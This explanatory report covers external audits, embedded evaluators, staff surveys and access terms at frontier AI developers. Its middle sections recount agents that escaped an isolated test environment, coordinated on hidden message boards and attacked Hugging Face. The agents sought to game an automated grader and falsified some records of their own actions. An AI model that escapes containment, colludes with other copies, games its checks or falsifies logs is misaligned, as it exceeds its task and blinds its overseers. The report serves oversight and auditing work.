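# External audits and staff surveys for finding safety problems at AI developers

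## What an external safety audit is, and how it differs from a company's own checks

An external safety audit is a check of an AI developer's safety claims and practices by people the developer does not employ, using non-public information. "AI developer" here means a company, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or OpenAI, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The dangers range from models that help someone build a biological weapon to models that work against their developers' intentions, and the companies hold most of the evidence about them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that publishing more of this evidence cannot fully solve the problem, because some of the detail is rightly confidential and much of it takes an expert to interpret. They favour having independent outsiders read the confidential material and publish a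 conclusion, as financial auditors do with company accounts.

### The checks a developer runs on itself

A developer normally tests a model before releasing it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes two stages. Internal teams first measure what the model can do, such as whether it could substantially help someone make a biological weapon. If the results cross a threshold the company has set, the teams add safeguards, test whether these work, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

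The thresholds usually come from a published safety framework, a document in which a company states what it will do as its models become more dangerous. Anthropic issued the first in September 2023, and other developers followed. These frameworks began as voluntary documents, and a company can change its own. The newsletter report Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* describes one such change. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth tier of safeguards by the time its models reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under third-tier protections. It had set general capability thresholds for the fourth tier by then, but not the detailed "warning sign evaluations" it had originally promised. Anthropic replied that the 2023 text was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the tiers worked. Whether or not that reply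 is right, Anthropic both wrote the standard and decided whether it had met it.

A risk report is a developer's written argument about how much danger its models pose, and why. METR (2026), an outside evaluation nonprofit, reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risk of catastrophe if Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable Anthropic model automated research and development.

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, propose that developers borrow another check from banks and listed companies. An internal audit function examines whether an organisation's controls work and reports directly to the board, so that the managers under examination do not stand between the findings and the directors. By design it may look at anything in the company. In an AI developer it could work at three levels:

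- **Model:** do the tests for dangerous capabilities reflect how the model really behaves, and do the safeguards block what they should?
- **System:** do access controls, logging, monitoring and protection against theft of the model hold up in daily operation?
- **Governance:** who can approve a release, who can stop one, and how does a warning reach them?

Model-level findings give the most direct view of danger, but they become outdated fastest because new models and new ways around safeguards keep appearing. Governance changes more slowly and costs less to audit. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that any assurance then in use covered company-wide governance or compliance with the safety frameworks. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which many developers have signed, calls for some checking of governance. Signatories must make someone responsible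 for assessing whether their risk processes are adequate, and the results must go to the board or an equivalent body, but each company decides who does the assessing.

A developer can also give employees a channel, such as a hotline or a named officer, for raising safety concerns without going to their own manager. The channel works only if employees trust it, and the company still decides what happens to each report.

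### What makes a check an external audit

In all of these cases, the company that wants to release a model also judges whether it is safe enough to release. External auditing is an attempt to separate the two roles.

Brundage and colleagues distinguish four terms for outside scrutiny that people in the field often use interchangeably. *Verification* means confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as a stated figure for the computing power used in training. *Evaluation* means measuring or analysing the properties of a model or of the organisation that operates it. An *assessment* involves verification, evaluation or both. An *audit* is a stricter kind of assessment, in which a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims, and gives assurance that the information is accurate or that the organisation meets the relevant standards.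 For the most capable AI, they say the auditors must be third parties with deep and secure access to non-public information. They acknowledge that an audit needs meaningful standards, and that these are still immature in AI safety.

Internal and external audits are better distinguished by who receives the findings than by who employs the auditors, since a company can hire an outside firm to run its internal audit. An internal auditor reports to the board, while an external auditor is also supposed to inform people outside the company, such as customers, insurers, legislators and the public, who would otherwise have to rely on the company's own account.

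For example, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR used a private version of Anthropic's August report and a large amount of other non-public data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, and also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Someone who had read only the public report would have had little basis for the second judgement.

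Audits differ in how much confidence their results deserve, so Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels. At the lowest, which they describe as the peak of current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. They say the top two levels are not yet feasible, for both technical and organisational reasons. Auditors today can find errors and weak arguments, but would struggle to detect deliberate deception by a company.

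### Activities often confused with an audit

Outside organisations have tested individual models for years. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the arrangement for GPT-5, in which outside groups examined the model's ability to hack, deceive and plan laboratory work, along with other risks. They received early versions of the model, in some cases with safeguards removed, and some could read its written reasoning. They signed non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviewed and approved what they published. Such a test can be an important part of an audit, but by itself it reveals little about how the company uses the model internally, who monitors it, or what happens after an alarm.

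In 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped an isolated environment and carried out a multi-day attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source models and data. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo sells its services as an evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but a test just before release still comes too late to prevent harm from a model already in use inside the company.

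**Public scorecards.** A scorecard compares companies using public documents and whatever else the companies choose to add. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades developers on safety, sent them a questionnaire. OpenAI answered that its outside testers were the American and British AI safety institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, and that assessors had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates for launch. Such answers help readers compare companies, and a company may regret giving a false one. But they are still the company's own account, and the nonprofit cannot check them against the company's internal files.

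**Whistleblowing.** A whistleblower is an insider who discloses information without the employer's permission. This may include information that no contract would have let an auditor see. But a whistleblower's account depends on what one person happened to witness, whereas an auditor can plan a search and look for contrary evidence. Permission is the main legal and practical difference, and employees cannot always tell what they are allowed to share. According to thezvi's newsletter article *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they may make other employees more careful around assessors.

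**Regulatory inspections.** A regulator with inspection powers can demand access, and the company does not choose the inspector. Anthropic has compared its outside evaluators to the examiners whom financial regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the parallel is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. One obvious difference is that nobody obliged Anthropic to admit its evaluators. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* cites experts who worry about independence because Anthropic and OpenAI pick their own reviewers. A state can also sue without the company's consent. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement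 with four firms*.

### Evidence from records and evidence from people

An assessor inside a company can examine its documents and systems and talk to its staff. Documents include safety policies, test results, incident records and the minutes of the committee that approved a release. They are good evidence of what the company decided and what it meant to do. The Frontier Model Forum cautions that documentation shows how a safeguard is intended to work, but not how it performs under stress.

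Direct access to systems fills part of that gap. An assessor who can read logs, sample saved versions of a model from different points in training, or attack a monitoring tool can find out what happens in practice. One METR staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring and securing AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Reading the specifications alone would probably not have revealed them.

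Even good records are incomplete. They may show that a team completed a safety test but not that the team had asked for another month. They also won't include a worry that an engineer raised over lunch or decided not to raise. Staff can explain which written rules people follow in practice and point out problems that the assessor did not know to look for. "They tell you what you're missing," Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says of employees in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

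Employee testimony also has limits. An employee sees only part of a large company, may remember wrongly, and may have a grievance or a reason to please. A few interviews can establish that someone holds a concern, but an assessor has to ask all staff the same questions in a survey to learn how many share it. Neither interviews nor surveys can show that a safeguard works. Testimony is most useful when combined with records, because an employee can tell the assessor which logs to check, and the assessor can use those logs to see whether the employee was right. Under Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, as thezvi quotes it, Apollo cannot publish information from employee discussions unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish the finding independently.

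### The main assessors

A small number of organisations do most of this work:

- **METR**, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is an American nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do without human help and reviews developers' risk reports. Beth Barnes, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, founded it in 2022, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*
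- **Apollo Research** looks for models that deceive or secretly pursue their own aims. Its *Scheming research* page lists an assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception and sabotage in July 2026.
- **SecureBio** is a biosecurity nonprofit. It tests models' knowledge of virology and, as CNA reported in October 2026, was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.
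- **Transluce** is a nonprofit research laboratory that, in its work with OpenAI, examines the quality and coverage of the company's own alignment tests, meaning tests of whether a model behaves as its developer intends.
- **Goodfire** is a company that studies the internal workings of models, and at OpenAI it will analyse them during training.
- **The UK AI Security Institute** is a government body that tests models by agreement with developers. Brundage and colleagues credit its work, and that of its American counterpart, with finding safety problems that developers fixed before release.

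Some of these organisations' work is not auditing. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes outsiders who check a developer's claims from those who supply expertise or extra labour. Goodfire's assignment is closer to the second kind, since it is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish what it learns. Commercial firms are also entering the field. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that the company and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work.

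### From informal pilots to assessors inside the company

METR's history shows how recent external AI audits are. Its founders, then part of the Alignment Research Center, had early access to OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, and outsiders began calling the organisation an auditor. METR publicly rejected that description. It called the work research collaborations, or informal pilots of what an audit might involve, and said that nobody should regard GPT-4 or Claude as audited. It gave three reasons. Confidentiality agreements covered everything, so METR had neither a right nor a duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. No one had formally agreed that the results would inform a decision to release. METR's access was also too limited for a proper evaluation. With GPT-4, the team could not train the model further to bring out hidden abilities, and never saw the final version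 that OpenAI released.

On 28 October 2025, METR published the first outside review of a developer's risk report, which covered the danger that Anthropic's models might commit sabotage. In early 2026, METR ran a pilot exercise at four companies that was not limited to a single report or model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the exercise.

After the Hugging Face attack, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to admit embedded assessors, outsiders who work within the company for a period with access to some of its systems and staff. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like" access for a team from METR, which has six people in the company's offices. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, each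 with a narrower assignment.

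## How safety problems escape internal processes

A safety problem can exist inside an AI developer for months without appearing in the company's risk report. One team may know about it without the people writing the report ever hearing of it. A manager may overrule an employee who reports it, or an employee may notice it and keep quiet. The problem may also go unnoticed because nobody has looked for it. An assessor has to search differently in each case. If employees kept their concerns to themselves, there are no documents to read. Interviews won't uncover a problem that nobody looked for, since it has no witnesses.

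The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 shows how several of these failures can combine. OpenAI, outside investigators and journalists have each published a partial account.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had switched off some safeguards to see their full ability. It ran the models as agents, with each copy working through a long task on a computer by itself, in an environment meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. Agents escaped this environment, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems, looking for material that would help them pass the test. Most of the agents responsible ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and a few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network only on 19 July, connected it to the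 break-in the next day, and told the public on 21 July.

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI described earlier signals, some of which it concedes could have triggered a faster response:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board that other agents could read, and saw cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a hacking test whose agents were using a message board. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.
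- On 5 July, after heavy agent activity had knocked out an internal service, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, closed the gaps it had found and resumed testing on 7 July.

By 8 July the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) said more bluntly than the company did that OpenAI had missed some warning signs and failed to act on others.

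### When only one team knows

The leaders who handled the July outage lacked important information held by the team that saw the agents' messages in May and the responders who found the message board in June. OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its security team blocked a known weakness, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which incidentally wiped the message board. But nobody had yet understood the significance of agents cooperating when they should have been working alone, and the tests restarted with that tendency intact. Some of the agents that built the next board ran on a model trained while the first board existed. In August, OpenAI was still reviewing the practices that had shaped its response.

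A risk report can fail in the same way. Its writers depend on what other teams send them, so they can state in good faith that the company has seen no agents evading its controls when another team has seen exactly that. To catch this, an assessor can take individual claims from the report to the teams closest to the facts and ask for the logs and incident tickets behind them. An assessor who interviews only the report's writers will tend to get the same information the report already contains. Asking several teams the same question separately also helps, because contradictory answers are worth pursuing even if no team is hiding anything.

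### When managers overrule a warning

*OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026), a New York Times article, reports that two OpenAI employees emailed top executives months before the attack to say that the company was not appropriately monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests needed to move forward as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The reporters viewed these messages. The employees said that no additional security protocols followed. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said that the company took all security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them, but he also acknowledged "a need to move faster" on security.

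The employees are anonymous and the emails are unpublished, so outsiders cannot judge how specific the warning was. Still, its subject was close to what later went wrong. The attack came out of a test, and OpenAI took about a week to notice it. Employees of a large company raise many concerns, and reporters mostly hear about the ones that came true. An assessor who arrives before any disaster has to decide which overruled warnings were good without knowing which will come true.

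The best records to start with are emails to executives, minutes of release meetings, and tickets in which someone asked for a delay. The assessor has to request objections specifically, because the file on a release may contain only the approvals. They can then interview both the person who gave the warning and the person who decided against it. Overruling an employee is not in itself a failure, since a manager may have had evidence that the employee lacked. But if the only recorded reason is the release date, an outsider can reasonably ask who, if anyone, weighed the danger.

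On-call staff investigated the alert of 27 June but made the wrong decision. OpenAI's account contains no sign that anyone argued for stopping the test or was silenced, so interviews about suppressed warnings would probably not reveal this mistake. An assessor could find it by having someone who wasn't involved reassess a sample of alerts that the company closed without stopping anything.

Reports from outside the company can also stall. Frenkel and colleagues describe a serious bug in ChatGPT that researchers at the Objective-See Foundation, a security nonprofit, reported in September. The report stalled in OpenAI's official programme until Patrick Wardle, an analyst at the foundation, contacted friends at the company and its chief information security officer. OpenAI then fixed the bug. An assessor can track a batch of such reports from arrival to repair to see whether the official route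 works for people who don't know anyone at the company.

AI developers sometimes act on warnings from staff. In late September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of security concerns its own researchers had raised. But the company was under intense public scrutiny by then, so the decision is weak evidence of how it would have treated the same concerns in the spring.

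### When people keep quiet

No published account of the incident identifies an employee who saw the danger and said nothing. This is weak evidence that no such employee existed, because someone who stayed silent would have left no email for a journalist or investigator to find.

A survey published in October by a firm called Movchan Agency suggests that AI workers commonly stay silent about their concerns. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 82% of AI workers had stayed quiet in an internal meeting about a "safety, capability, or accuracy" concern because speaking up felt professionally risky, and 54% had done so more than once. When asked why, 42% cited fear of an industry blacklist and 40% cited fear of losing equity, the company shares that many technology workers receive as part of their pay but fully own only after some years.

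The 82% figure covers concerns about capability and accuracy as well as safety, so it would include someone who let an inflated sales claim pass. As reported, it also covers a person's whole career, and staying silent in one meeting is enough to be counted. "AI workers" could include people at thousands of businesses that build products on other companies' models, whose worries have little to do with catastrophic risk. The figure can't be reliably applied to OpenAI or Anthropic without knowing whom Movchan Agency asked, how it found them and how many declined. The reasons people gave for staying silent are more useful to an assessor than the percentage, because the threats of blacklisting and lost shares would be especially strong at a leading developer. OpenAI's staff also have to consider the dismissal of three safety researchers.

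People who stay quiet in a meeting may still talk elsewhere. Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns* reports that more than two dozen sources described internal disagreements at leading AI companies to Axios, and that several workers doubted how seriously management took safety. The natural methods are therefore private interviews, where people can explain what they saw, and anonymous surveys, which can reach people who would never agree to an interview. A document can show at most that someone with relevant knowledge attended a meeting and made no recorded objection, which gives the assessor another person to interview.

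### When nobody looks

After the attack, OpenAI's researchers improved their automated monitors and ran them over the records of an earlier training run that had contributed to the internal model. They found that elaborate cheating and severe cases of forbidden communication between agents had both become more common as the run went on. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* highlights the related finding that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. This evidence existed before the attack, but nobody had searched it with a tool that could detect the behaviour.

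Two other gaps were simpler. OpenAI concluded that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe, but it was not running them in the internal tests. Before the incident, none of the company's models had produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Even without foreseeing an attack on another company, a reviewer could have asked what a very persistent agent would do when its task might be impossible.

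Staff cannot report problems that none of them has noticed, so interviews and surveys are weak methods for finding these. They can help indirectly, because engineers often know which systems nobody watches. Otherwise, assessors have to look for the problems themselves. They can ask for a list of every place where the company runs its models, including training runs and tests, and check which are monitored. They can also search samples of the logs for behaviour that the company's monitors do not cover, or attack the monitors directly. In October 2026, METR published the results of an exercise at OpenAI similar to its earlier one at Anthropic. This time, a METR employee worked with an employee of Redwood Research, an independent AI safety research group, and they also found new vulnerabilities.

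A single search can miss cases. In September, a retrospective review at OpenAI found further cases of unauthorised internet access that the company had not detected at the time. OpenAI's latest model had also broken through newly installed safeguards. The company paused training of its most advanced models while it investigated.

### What an investigation after an incident should ask

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, METR published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. A model's propensities are what it tends to do, rather than what it can do. METR wants developers to log incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, the investigation of the worst ones.

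The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists questions for such investigations. Some are about which models took part, under what conditions, and with which safeguards running. Others are about how the agents' reasoning changed over time, whether they deceived people or colluded with other copies, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. The remaining questions are about causes: whether researchers can trace the behaviour to particular training runs that reinforced it, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would reliably deal with its source.

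METR asks for the access investigators would need to answer these questions. Transcripts, the step-by-step records of what an agent reasoned and did, can show what happened, but investigators also need to run the model themselves to learn what it would have done under different conditions. To learn where a behaviour came from, they need to search the training data for earlier examples. For a more thorough answer, METR suggests ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and see how the resulting model's behaviour changes. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, but accepts that a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner.

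### What METR and Redwood Research added

OpenAI agreed to the narrower kind the next day. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is Redwood's chief scientist. They had seven questions to answer: which models were involved, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the design of the hacking test had contributed.

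The table compares the access in METR's July outline with what the investigators received.

| Access in METR's outline | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| Run all the models involved | No access to the main model, which OpenAI said its own researchers could not query either |
| Complete transcripts, or the means to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, covering slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board, and a copy of the board's messages |
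| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None; the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on OpenAI's premises, over three visits |

Even this was more than the two days originally planned. For the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. They noted the gaps in their draft reports, and OpenAI invited them back and supplied a much broader set. With the extra time, the investigators corrected at least one basic misunderstanding. They had thought a word that recurred throughout the agents' messages referred to a stage in a project, but it was the name of an agent.

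The report by Wijk and colleagues ran to 91 pages and OpenAI's own to 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They also found that many agents already had an answer, obtained by cheating, and mainly wanted to learn how the automated grader worked so that the answer would look legitimate, whereas early accounts had emphasised the theft of the test's solutions. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task, but more than 90% of those active on the board at the time joined in.

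The most troubling finding for auditors is that agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts. Every case the investigators found was a small and obvious experiment, but they could not rule out subtler ones. An assessor who checks an employee's story against the logs, or a company's claim against its monitoring data, assumes that these records are reliable. METR argued in October that developers should protect the tools that record agents' behaviour as critical security infrastructure.

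The three investigators had far too much text to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These agents made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The investigators saw no sign of deliberate lying but were not confident that they would have detected it.

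METR took no payment for the work, but OpenAI supplied computing credits worth roughly $400,000 for the analysis and could redact non-public information. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected judgement calls in the drafting. They stand by their conclusions and regard the exercise as an excellent precedent. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation* faulted OpenAI for demanding restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates plane crashes, and thought legislators should consider requiring it for severe incidents.

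The agreed scope matters more here than any pressure on the wording. It excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the company's own investigation, its planned repairs and the events in training in May. The investigators so had no mandate to ask why the team that saw the message board in May had not alerted the people who needed to know, or why on-call staff let the test continue in June. OpenAI itself made those events public, and the New York Times reported the two employees' emails a month later. The nine researchers who spoke to the investigators answered questions about the agents' behaviour and the data. None of the seven questions covered who at OpenAI had raised concerns before July or what their managers did about them.

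## Agreeing access, scope and independence

Every outside assessment has limits on what it may cover, as the Hugging Face investigation did, and the developer and the assessor set most of them before work starts. They have to agree on what question the assessor will answer, which systems, records and people the assessor can reach, how long the work will last, who pays and who can end it. Brundage and colleagues note that developers typically set these terms in one-off contracts that the public rarely sees. Many outside assessors never reach such an agreement and, according to the newsletter article *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, typically reach a model only through its public programming interface, as a customer would.

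### Choosing the question

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes starting from a developer's own safety claims, which the assessor tries to verify or falsify. Apollo designed the approach for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer to pursue goals nobody intended it to have. When a claim is specific, both sides know what would count as an answer. But the developer decides what to claim. If it has never made a claim about how on-call staff respond to alarms, an assessor who works only from claims has no reason to examine those responses.

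In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Cotra was one of the Hugging Face investigators, but writes here in a personal capacity. She argues that companies do not usually make structured, standardised claims that an outsider could cleanly test, and that there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. A model may do well on a company's alignment tests only because its training taught it to game them. Cotra still sees a role for verification, but she wants the evidence about risk to be public, because people need to inspect the judgements made from it to develop good standards.

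Her objection matters most for broad claims. An assessor can check whether a monitor was running on a given date without any new science. One of the claims Apollo is now examining at OpenAI, "Training did not incentivise subversion", is much harder to check, because two competent assessors could look at the same training data and disagree about what would refute it.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own methods and measures, and to adjust the scope when something unexpected turns up. A contract can allow for this by naming a subject, such as monitoring of internal deployment, and leaving the assessor free to follow leads within it. Without such a clause, the assessor needs the company's permission each time, as the Hugging Face investigators did for their third visit.

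The purpose of the work also affects which terms matter. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) lists supplementing a company's expertise and confirming its claims for the public among the uses for outsiders. Outsiders need the right to publish for the second use, but not necessarily for the first.

### Access to systems, records and people

Depending on the question, an auditor may need to interview staff and see a model's internal workings, its training process, how the company allocates its computing power, and records of the company's decisions. Better access makes the auditor less likely to miss a dangerous ability the model has, or to credit it with one it lacks. The EU's code of practice calls for giving outside model evaluators "appropriate" access, but it does not define the word.

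Developers have real reasons to withhold some things. Each outsider with access to an unreleased model is another person a thief could target. In 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later systematically probed METR's publicly accessible infrastructure. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but a company about to share its secrets would reasonably ask about the incidents.

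Brundage and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce the risk. The company can show its most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on its own premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Or an AI system can analyse material that is too sensitive to share and give the auditors a summary. The second method needs caution because AI agents made errors when analysing the Hugging Face transcripts.

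### Length, payment and the power to stop

AI systems change so often that a sound conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend that auditors examine slow-changing areas such as governance in depth at intervals, carry out extra reviews after major releases and serious incidents, and use automated monitoring for whatever changes daily. Auditors would also state the conditions under which each finding is valid, and the finding would lapse when those conditions no longer hold. A visit of a few weeks can answer a narrow question about one model, but the answer may not apply to the next one.

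An assessor paid by the company under review has a reason to please it. Donations avoid this problem, but Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes philanthropic money as unpredictable and too scarce to support the work at scale. It proposes that developers pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum convening the founding members and providing the first money. No assessor would then depend on a single client. But the money would still come from the industry, and the Forum is an industry body, so the fund would need trustees whom the companies could not replace.

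A company can also pressure an assessor without changing its funding. If the arrangement is voluntary, the company can decline to renew it after an unflattering report, and an assessor who expects this may soften the report. A contract cannot oblige the company to renew, but it can reduce this pressure by fixing the length of the work at the start and letting the assessor say publicly if the company ends it early.

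### Four levels of assurance

The agreed terms limit how much confidence the result can deserve. Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) are meant to make that limit clear to readers.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the auditor can conclude | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Peak of current practice; recommended baseline for all frontier AI |
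| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and less of the company's word | Risks across the company as well as in one system | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still, across the company's systems and processes | Broader and firmer findings, though serious deception remains possible | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Evidence that would hold up even if the company were dishonest | The company is not deceiving the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

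By "frontier AI" they mean general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best.

Suppose a developer claims that it monitors all internal use of its models. At the first level, an auditor might read the description of the monitoring tool and test it on a model that the company provides. At the second level, the auditor could compare the company's list of internal uses with its logs and ask engineers what is missing from the list. To reach the fourth level, the auditor would have to rule out the possibility that some machines were running a model the company had kept off every list, which might mean accounting for all the company's computing power.

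The levels also help readers interpret a reassuring result. "We found no evidence of sabotage" is a much weaker statement at AAL-1 than at AAL-3. Several of the paper's co-authors work for METR, Apollo or Transluce, which stand to gain if developers commission more audits. But they rate the best current audits at the lowest of the four levels, which does little to promote their employers' services.

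### What the assessors asked for

On 18 September 2026, shortly after the heads of several AI companies had called for embedded evaluators, an open letter set out terms. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) carried more than 100 signatures, including those of the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The forum is an industry group of organisations that evaluate AI. The signatories set five conditions:

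- **Independence.** Developers should not own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on its findings. The evaluator keeps full editorial control.
- **Several evaluators.** Each developer should admit more than one organisation, with expertise in different risks, and let them explain where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
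- **Transparency.** Evaluators should publish their methods, their findings and the terms of their access, and be able to speak to the company's board without a filter. The company may redact only for a limited time and to protect a few critical interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
- **Protection from retaliation.** A company should not be able to punish an evaluator for an unflattering conclusion, whether by suing it or by endangering its funding.
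- **Employee-level access.** Evaluators should see what the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments see, and speak to relevant staff candidly and one to one. The only exception is for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

On 14 October, METR made its own proposal, which CNA reported called for private interviews with staff, timely publication of assessments, and openness about redactions and the limits of METR's access. These requests overlap heavily with the letter, but METR made them during negotiations in which, according to Reuters, Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outsiders could publish. Anthropic announced its terms for METR the next day.

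### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic is creating three tiers of access for evaluators. First-tier evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators can challenge in public. Third-tier evaluators also get employee-like access, with publication rights similar to those in the second tier. METR was the only evaluator in the third tier when Anthropic announced the scheme.

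Anthropic has given six METR researchers company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of its own risk assessment teams. It is also encouraging employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. This encouragement matters because employees who are unsure what the rules allow will often say nothing. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can say publicly what kind of information was removed and whether it agrees with the removal, without revealing the information.

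METR still has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (the design of the neural network). The open letter allowed for withholding customer data but not the other two, and either could matter. If a company's lawyers run the internal inquiry into an incident, much of the record may become privileged. As for architecture, a person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that information the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also bear on how risky a model is.

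The terms can vary widely within a single company. SecureBio is in the first tier, so it needs Anthropic's permission to publish its review of the weapons chapter in the company's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights after the review. Until then, if SecureBio publishes nothing on a point, readers cannot tell whether it found nothing or Anthropic withheld approval.

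### OpenAI's four agreements

In its four agreements of November 2026, OpenAI starts from the question to be investigated and grants the access needed to answer it. All four concern alignment and safeguards during training and internal use.

| Assessor | Question | Access | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Could models covertly work against their developer, and would the safeguards detect it? | Selected models and saved versions from training, relevant code and data, monitoring systems, approved staff | Four months, with a team of six |
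| METR | What misaligned behaviour occurred in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including any that its tests and monitors missed? | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | First phase covers one run; a second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement on scope |
| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's own alignment tests, and what do they leave out? | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents, researchers who can explain them | Six weeks, with a further eight or so planned for early 2027 |
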